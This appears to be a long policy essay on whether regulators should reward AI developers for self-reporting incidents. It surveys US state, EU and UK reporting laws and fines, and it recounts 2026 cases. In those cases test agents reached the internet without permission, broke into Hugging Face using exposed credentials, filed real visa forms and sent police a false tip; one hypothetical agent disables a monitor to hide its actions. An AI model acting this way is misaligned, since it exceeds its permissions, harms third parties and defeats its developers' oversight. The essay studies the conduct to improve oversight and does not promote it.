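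Leniency also gives less reason to believe a confession. A developer that expects a heavy fine is unlikely to confess to something that never happened, but one that expects immunity and some public credit for openness has less to lose. Haase's affidavit shows how the hope of a reward can distort a confession. Admitting to a grave crime would normally make him more believable, but he thought it might get him out of prison. His account of the planted guns was true, but police found nothing to support his claims of bribery.

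In a self-report, the developer might also accuse others, blaming an outside attacker for tricking the agent or a contractor for leaving a gap in the sandbox. Either claim would shift responsibility away from the developer, so the regulator would need evidence for it from a source the developer does not control.

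## What AI developers must report and what fines they face

An authority can offer leniency only on a penalty it could otherwise impose. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some incidents and set fines for those that don't. As of December 2026, only the California and EU laws are in force. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, as do most provisions of Illinois's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Britain has no equivalent law.

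### The three state laws

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and legislators in New York and Illinois later borrowed heavily from it. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

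- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

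A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

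California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that is still investigating therefore has more room to delay in California, because it can argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" anything. In all three states, the reporting period may never begin for a developer that doesn't read its logs. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

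The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

In the earlier example of the agent that broke into a parcel company's server, the developer would not have to mention the alert its staff dismissed under any of these items. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, so leaving out the alert might still be a violation. But this ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it would apply only if the break-in was relevant to a risk of mass harm.

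Developers in California report to the Office of Emergency Services, those in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and those in Illinois to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Journalists cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests. The attorneys general, who bring the penalty cases, can see them, because Illinois's receives every report directly and the agencies in California and New York can pass theirs on. None of the reporting rules prohibits using a report against the developer that filed it, so the report could become the main evidence against that developer.

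California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York and Illinois also cap fines at $1 million for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for later ones. The original version of New York's law set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these fines apply only to large ones.

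None of the three laws sets a fine for the incident itself. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) penalises a large developer that fails to report an incident, publish a required document, complete its annual audit or comply with its own "frontier AI framework", or that makes a misleading statement. The other two states penalise the same conduct, except for skipping the audit, which only Illinois requires.

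The framework is a safety plan that large developers must write and publish, though Illinois doesn't require one until 2028. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the framework's commitments are legally binding in California. If the developer in the example had promised that staff would investigate every monitor alert, the dismissed alert would be a violation, and a candid report would reveal it. A developer with a vaguer framework could report the same facts with less risk.

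### Incidents below the threshold

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that these laws miss many of the incidents that governments most need to know about. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a near miss can qualify only under the fourth, deception.

The parcel company break-in would probably not qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would count as deception only if it met several conditions. The agent must have deceived its developer, but it may have just used a password it found, without hiding anything. The incident must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit deception, which it probably did, because the developer was testing programming. Finally, the break-in must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition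 to meet, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than one with mass casualties.

They developed this analysis after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and they concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, later told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His statement doesn't bind a court, but his office receives the reports, so developers will probably follow his reading.

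Arnold and Llerena also object that developers may not have the information they need to apply the definition until after an investigation. It can take detailed work to establish whether a model was being deceptive or whether an incident points to a larger danger, and reporting is meant to produce that information.

The narrow definition is partly justified, because officials could miss serious cases if developers had to report every odd test result, and few minor escapes justify a 72-hour deadline. But the required reports are only a few sentences long, so a moderately wider duty would add little work for developers, and Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for less urgent incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

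Officials may learn of some incidents below the threshold in other ways. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An escape might appear in a summary, but only if the developer assessed the risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them badly if they must report only when they carry one out and no rule sets a minimum standard.

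An employee could also come forward. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But if the law doesn't require a company to report an incident, its silence is not a violation. To be protected, an engineer who revealed the parcel company break-in would have to show that it pointed to a catastrophic danger, or that the company had broken some other rule, such as its own framework.

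General US law requires companies to disclose some incidents. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice of certain breaches of personal data. If the agent had opened files of customer data, the parcel company would probably have to notify those customers, but it doesn't know about the break-in. The developer knows but may have no duty to tell anyone.

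Developers face no fine for failing to report incidents like this, so a discount on that fine is worth nothing. Reporting could still expose a developer to a penalty for breaching its own framework. These laws therefore give developers a reason not to volunteer an incident if the report would reveal such a breach.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act covers more developers and more incidents than the state laws. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Kodama and Chen explain that these duties apply to a company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws.

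The exact deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which sets out steps that developers can take to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations.

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
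| Incident in which someone dies | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt, which is the main practical difference from the state laws. Opening a few directories at a parcel company may not be serious enough, but compromising many of its servers probably would be.

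A developer might still argue that an escape during testing falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for an agent built on a model the developer already sells.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, a report under the Code covers the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving its models, and give users a clear way to report problems.

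A developer that left the dismissed alert out of its root-cause analysis would be withholding information the Code requires. European officials should therefore learn more from each report than American officials do, but a full report also gives them more evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

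This ceiling applies to fines for failing to report and for many of the failures that lead to incidents. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to adequately protect their models and computer systems. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for poor security even if its report was prompt and complete. In the three US states, poor security leads to a fine only if it violates the developer's own framework or another rule about documents and statements.

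### What Britain requires

Britain has no law that specifically requires AI developers to report AI incidents, and no fines specific to frontier AI. The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement and has no statutory power to demand an incident report.

General UK data protection law still applies. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The maximum fine for failing to notify is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As in the United States, the duty to notify would mostly fall on the company that the agent broke into.

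A British minister who wanted to apply the logic of special remission to AI incidents would therefore have no AI-specific fine to reduce. Parliament would first have to create a duty to report and a penalty.

### Whether a self-report already earns credit

The three state laws tie the size of a fine to the severity of the violation and list no other factor. A court might decide that a violation was less severe because the developer admitted it promptly, but a developer cannot count on that. California and Illinois do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models. Both states encourage these reports but offer nothing in return.

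Only the attorneys general can bring these cases, so they can decline to sue a developer that came forward, or settle for a smaller penalty. This resembles clemency because an official decides after the incident whether to show leniency and is not obliged to, but the decision would come before a court had imposed any penalty.

The EU AI Act has a provision on credit for self-reporting, but it applies to different cases. Article 99 covers most fines that national authorities impose, such as those on companies that sell or use a high-risk AI system. Its seventh paragraph tells the authorities to consider, where appropriate, factors including the company's co-operation, its efforts to reduce the harm and how the authority learned of the infringement, "in particular whether, and if so to what extent, the operator notified the infringement".

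Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, lists far fewer factors. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the provider has made to the Commission or in a code of practice. The article doesn't mention notification or co-operation. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could therefore have an explicit basis for claiming credit for notification or co-operation in a case about the tool, but not in a case about the model.

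The Commission could still give credit for reporting despite the omission. It could reason that a prompt report shortened the infringement, or that a large fine on a candid developer would be disproportionate. A signatory could also point out that it kept its promise under the Code to report incidents. But before a developer reports, its lawyer could not tell it how much any of these arguments would reduce the fine.

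Even if Article 101 did include notification, it might not help a developer that had to report anyway. Article 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has a notification factor worded almost the same as the one in Article 99. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to apply it in *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR*. A company that voluntarily reports an infringement before the authority knows about it may receive credit. The Board treats notification as neutral if the law already required it, as it does for many data breaches. It also treats ordinary co-operation with an investigation as neutral, because companies have a duty to co-operate.

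The Board reasons that companies should not earn a discount for obeying the law. If the Commission applied this reasoning to AI models, a developer would get no credit for sending the AI Office a report that Article 55 requires, only for reporting incidents that Article 55 does not cover. The reporting duty in the US states is narrow, so most reports there would be voluntary and would deserve credit under the same reasoning, but the state statutes provide none.

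A developer might get around this because the wording refers to notifying an "infringement", and an incident report may not admit one. The developer in the example could report that its agent broke into a server without saying that its own security was unlawful. If it then volunteered that staff had ignored an alert, an authority could decide that this admission went beyond the required report. But this argument is weaker for signatories to the Code, because a proper root-cause analysis should already include the alert.

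### Leniency for the failure, the delay or both

The table compares these rules. It includes EU data protection law because that is where officials have explained most clearly how they treat self-reports.

| Law | What to report, and when | Maximum fine | Credit for a self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None stated |
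| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None stated |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None stated |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated, but commitments under the Code count |
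| EU data protection law | Personal data breaches that may put people at risk, within 72 hours where feasible | 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher, for failing to notify | Possible for a voluntary report; none for a required one |
| Britain | No duty specific to AI | No fine specific to AI | Not applicable |

A company that reports an incident late can face two fines, one for the failure that led to the incident and one for the delay. Data protection authorities fine companies for delay alone. In 2021, the Dutch authority announced a €475,000 fine for Booking.com, the travel website, because it reported a data breach 22 days late.

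Suppose the agent in the example had also disabled a monitor to hide what it did, and the incident clearly counted as a critical safety incident under California law. The developer, which is large enough to face fines, discovers this but doesn't report it for 40 days. By then it could owe up to $1 million for missing the 15-day deadline and up to another $1 million for breaking the promise in its framework to investigate alerts.

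If the state waived only the fine for the broken promise, a developer would have a good reason to report by day 15. The waiver would help less after that, because a report on day 40 would still prove that the developer was late. If the state waived only the fine for lateness, a developer could report late without being fined for the delay, but the report would still reveal the broken promise, and the deadline would be easier to ignore.

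Waiving both fines would do the most to encourage developers to report incidents they have already concealed. It would also treat a developer that waited 40 days as generously as one that reported on the second day. The state could limit this problem by offering a smaller reduction for late reports, and none once officials had learned of the incident from someone else.

If state law doesn't require a report, as with the original parcel company break-in, the state has no reporting delay to forgive. It could then offer leniency only for the underlying failure, and only if that failure broke the developer's framework or another rule that carries a fine.

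## What happened to AI developers that disclosed incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had taken unrequested actions on other people's systems during testing. California then sued OpenAI, the White House warned the industry about late reporting, and by December the European Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate both companies. Other developers could conclude that disclosing incidents gets them punished, although the authorities may have been reacting to weak safeguards, slow reporting and poor co-operation. If so, a developer that reports promptly and fully has less to fear.

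### OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first to late May, when a team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, security staff responded after agents overloaded an internal service. They repaired the service and the cyberattack tests resumed, but the leaders of the response did not know the agents had been using the service to communicate. The break-in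 began about six days later. OpenAI has software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity on its own network, and the next day its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its role, called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised a technical report.

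OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it made the connection on 20 July, taking about a day, when even New York's new law will allow 72 hours. But the disclosure came about eight weeks after the first warning. The victim had also gone public five days earlier and was already reconstructing what had happened, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have risked someone else tracing the agents back to it.

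OpenAI and California also disagree about who found out first. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, and in August that it had notified Hugging Face. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This would matter under any leniency rule for voluntary reports, because such rules usually give less credit, or none, to a company that reports after someone else has.

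OpenAI disclosed more over the next two months. On 28 July it added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. On 26 August it published the technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, released an independent investigation the same day.

Outsiders uncovered another incident in early September, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If OpenAI knew about the posts and told nobody, it concealed them, but its acknowledgement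 does not settle whether it had told any authority.

After the incident, even before any lawsuit, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. These disruptions came from fixing the problem rather than reporting it, but a developer that publicly discloses an incident may find it harder to delay the repairs.

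### California's investigation and lawsuit

OpenAI came under pressure to give more detail almost at once. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the 15 states in the group demanded that the company preserve every record of the breach, including any notes its agent had left for future versions of itself.

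California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three main allegations against OpenAI: that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that its testing was secure and closely watched, and that it "thwarted" Attorney General Bonta's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of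 a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms.

OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint cites that figure. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". There is little public evidence that the others were comparable, though his wording suggests they were. OpenAI wrote in July that it had found nothing else as severe, although its review was still under way. The complaint does list other serious intrusions, including some into foreign government databases that held health information. But Bonta complains that he lacks the details, so he cannot yet show how many of the 80 were dangerous. Working out how often OpenAI loses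 control of its agents would also require the number of test runs.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a company statement that lists what it has done since July:

- published a technical report and commissioned an independent one
- notified the organisations its models had affected
- strengthened safeguards across its research systems
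- created a framework for disclosing further incidents

The company also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The statement's only comment on the subpoenas is that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. No court has ruled on any of this.

Bonta brought the case under California's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A state official said the breach had not met SB 53's reporting threshold, but Bonta did not need that law, so a discount on SB 53 fines would have been worth nothing to OpenAI. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court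 could reach a far larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost and to change its practices. An order restricting how it tests models could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

### Anthropic's report of unintended actions

Anthropic's case is closer to a pure self-report, because no victim had spoken about its best-known incidents before Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on what they could read. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had "minimal real-world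 impact" and rated them well below the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Two of the incidents drew most of the attention. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. If Anthropic had noticed the first application in May, it could have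 prevented the other 19.

The second incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it landed on a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

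Anthropic didn't notice the tip for about ten weeks, until late September, which accounts for nearly all of that delay. It told the police in early October, at most a couple of weeks later, so it would probably have met a deadline that runs from discovery, such as California's 15 days. A reward for prompt reporting would have shortened only the time between discovering the tip and telling the police, unless it also led Anthropic to check its logs sooner.

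Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its report did not stop it from filing for a stock-market listing later in October. The planned listing might even have encouraged it to be open, since investors can sue a company that sells shares if it hides a material problem.

### Demands from Washington and Brussels

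The visa applications prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October. Anthropic's report did not identify the State Department, but a department spokesman did, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders said late notice, weak repairs and a refusal to accept responsibility "will not be tolerated".

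On 15 October, the task force held its first formal meeting. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, federal agencies published voluntary guidance with channels for sharing both incidents and near misses. The agencies asked that, before restarting a system, developers preserve evidence, work out root causes and write up what happened.

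"Immediately" is hard to apply without a rule that defines it. It could mean as soon as an engineer sees a strange log entry, or once the company has worked out what the entry means. OpenAI would have reported in late May under the first reading and on 20 July under the second. The task force also has no fine of its own for late reporting, so it cannot offer a reduced one to a developer that comes forward. A developer may comply anyway to keep the government's goodwill, but it has to guess what it will get in return.

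The European Commission may have stronger powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could end in AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover, though the companies may argue that the Act exempts their tests.

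It is less clear when European authorities first heard from OpenAI. In September, the company wrote on X that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Those agencies may include European regulators, but the statement gives no date for any notice.

### OpenAI's promise to disclose within days

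Before the White House asked for immediate disclosure, OpenAI had set itself slower deadlines. On 16 September, less than two weeks after the researchers exposed the wiki posts, it announced a framework for "tracking, investigating, and disclosing" cases in which its models misbehave. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of earlier incidents, including one in which models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data.

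Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out the deadlines:

| Track | When OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed deadline |

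OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes an investigation, and an employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standard.

The third track, which has the loosest deadline, covers the incidents that outsiders have most reason to care about. It would have included the Hugging Face breach, and also the invented break-in at the parcel company if the developer in that example had the same policy. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the loose deadline, because publishing a flaw in another company's system before that company repairs it could help attackers. But OpenAI could tell the victim privately long before it tells the public, and because its promise sets no date, it could wait a long time.

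The deadlines also don't cover incidents that OpenAI hasn't noticed. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest incident.

Nobody can fine OpenAI simply for missing these deadlines, but promising to meet them still carries some legal risk. Part of Bonta's case is that the company misled the public with assurances about its safeguards. If OpenAI broke its public promise to disclose within six days, it could face a similar claim, whereas a competitor that promised nothing would be harder to accuse. Voluntary commitments to report therefore need some protection or credit of their own, or cautious lawyers will advise against making them.

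### Whether the authorities punished candour

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask what each authority complained about and whether it would have acted if the developer had not disclosed the incident. The answers in the last column are judgements.

| Consequence | Main complaint | Likely without the developer's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen states' letter to OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards and oversight | Yes, if anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI |
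| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Weak safeguards, misleading assurances, withheld details | Yes, on the same condition, but with less evidence |
| Philadelphia police's criticism of Anthropic | Slow detection and reporting | No, since they had dismissed the tip as spam |
| White House task force's demand | Late notice and poor correction | Probably not in October, since Anthropic's visa case prompted it |
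| European Commission's planned investigations | Not yet public | Unclear |

Anthropic's self-report has so far brought mostly criticism and a demand addressed to the whole industry, which the company could probably have avoided by staying silent. OpenAI, whose best-known incident was already public when it spoke, faced the heavier consequence, the lawsuit. Anthropic's report was more voluntary but drew the milder response, which suggests that authorities were not punishing candour itself.

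The comparison is weak, though, because the incidents differed so much in severity. Breaking into a company's servers is far worse than filing visa forms that nobody processed, and that alone could explain why California sued OpenAI and not Anthropic. The more serious incidents that Anthropic reported in July and September would make a fairer comparison, and California's lawsuit still names only OpenAI. That might mean Bonta cares about co-operation as well as harm, or that he started with the most famous case. Anthropic's position could still get worse, since California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company's first disclosure.

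The authorities' written statements also favour the second explanation. Bonta, the Philadelphia police and the task force all complained about poor safeguards, delay or missing information, and none objected to a company having reported. These statements are weaker evidence than how the authorities used the reports, because no official would admit to punishing honesty.

Bonta used OpenAI's admissions against it. The figure of more than 80 came from the company, and it lets him present the breach as part of a pattern. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had conceded in August that it should have responded sooner to early signals. He may have sued because of the failures, but the company's disclosures made the lawsuit easier to bring and more damaging. A use restriction would have forced him to build his case from other sources, such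 as Hugging Face's records, and those would have revealed little about the other incidents.

OpenAI disclosed the 80 incidents to an office that was apparently already investigating it, so the disclosure is not a clear example of voluntary self-reporting. A developer that had volunteered the same list in June, before anyone had asked, would have a better claim to credit, though California law would not have guaranteed it any.

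If OpenAI did stonewall investigators, as alleged, it may have done so because it feared that candour would be punished. OpenAI published a long technical account but, according to Bonta, gave his investigators very little beyond what anyone could read online. A company's lawyers might well advise this if they expected every new document to be used as evidence against it. The company would then withhold details because it feared a lawsuit, and the attorney general would cite the withholding when he sued. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not explained its approach to the subpoenas, but if it is correct, punishing non-cooperation without also discouraging candour is harder than it looks.

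A better test would compare OpenAI with a developer that had a similar incident and told no one. OpenAI claims that every major lab has found the same problem in its models. If so, some labs may have said much less and avoided lawsuits and headlines, but outsiders cannot count hidden incidents. The wiki posts are the closest to an observed case of silence, and it did not work well. OpenAI lost control of the story to outside researchers and had to promise new disclosure rules the next day.

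Poor safeguards and alleged obstruction explain the lawsuit better than OpenAI's openness does. Even so, a lawyer advising another developer could point out that OpenAI's admissions were used in the complaint, that Anthropic was criticised for a tip the police had already discarded, and that no authority publicly offered either company anything in return. Bonta could still reward OpenAI in a settlement for helping Hugging Face investigate and for paying for outside scrutiny. Like a minister considering special remission, he would be deciding too late to influence whether OpenAI reported.

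## When reporting costs a developer less than silence

A lawyer advising a developer about an unreported incident has to compare two costs. If the developer reports, it pays the fine, minus any discount, and bears whatever else disclosure brings. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the incident comes to light, but then it may pay more. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- F, the fine for the failure behind the incident
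- d, the discount for reporting, as a share of F
- p, the detection probability, or the chance that an authority or the public learns of the incident if the developer says nothing
- u, the extra fine for concealment, as a share of F
- L, the follow-on costs, such as private lawsuits, other authorities' cases and lost business

Reporting costs (1 − d)F + L. Silence costs p[(1 + u)F + L] on average. Reporting is cheaper when

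(1 − d)F + L < p[(1 + u)F + L]

Dividing by F and rearranging gives the discount that a developer needs:

d > 1 − p(1 + u) + (1 − p)L/F

This calculation assumes that the developer is a company that knows all five numbers, minimises its average cost and is indifferent to risk. It also assumes that follow-on costs are the same whether the developer reports the incident or somebody else exposes it, that anyone who uncovers the incident also uncovers the concealment, and that managers want what is best for the company. In practice, a manager may prefer silence because the embarrassment of reporting comes now, while exposure may come after the manager has left. Other managers will report because they think it is right, whatever the discount.

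### How large the discount has to be

Suppose that p is 0.2, so one hidden incident in five comes to light. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) uses the same figure to illustrate the problem for corporate crime, and notes that there is little evidence on how often authorities detect it. The true figure for AI incidents is unknown.

| Extra fine for concealment | Follow-on costs | Discount must exceed |
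|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% |
| Equal to F | None | 60% |
| Equal to F | A quarter of F | 80% |
| Equal to F | Half of F | 100% |

With a fine of $1 million and nothing else at stake, silence costs $200,000 on average, so a developer will report only if the discount is more than 80%. An equal fine for concealment doubles the average cost of silence to $400,000, so a discount of just over 60% is enough. A large developer in California could face both fines if it broke its own safety framework and then hid a reportable incident.

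Follow-on costs of $250,000 raise the required discount back to 80%. At $500,000, even a full waiver only breaks even, because the developer loses $500,000 by reporting and the same amount on average by staying silent. A developer that reports always bears the follow-on costs, while a silent one bears them only one time in five, so each extra dollar of these costs adds 80 cents to the average cost of reporting relative to silence.

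A 50% discount doesn't make reporting cheaper than silence in any row of the table. If concealment carried an additional fine equal to the one for the incident, and there were no follow-on costs, the discount would work only if the detection probability were above 25%. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, observed that real discounts are often modest even when offenders who stay silent have a good chance of escaping punishment. Arlen reached a similar conclusion about the US guidelines for sentencing companies, and found them least generous to large firms whose managers took part in the crime, which are the cases where the government most needs help.

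### When follow-on costs dwarf the fine

Now suppose the law caps the fine at $1 million and the developer expects follow-on costs of $50 million. Even with a full waiver, reporting costs $50 million, while silence costs a fifth of $52 million, or $10.4 million. Under the formula, the discount would have to exceed 4,060%, so the regulator would have to forgive the fine and then pay the developer more than $39.6 million.

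Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why such payments are a bad idea. A company could encourage misconduct, profit from it and then collect a reward for reporting it. Payments could also keep a company in business when its activities do more harm than good. An AI developer that gained more from reporting an incident than it lost from the incident itself would have a reason to stage incidents, just as Haase and Bennett had a reason to plant guns.

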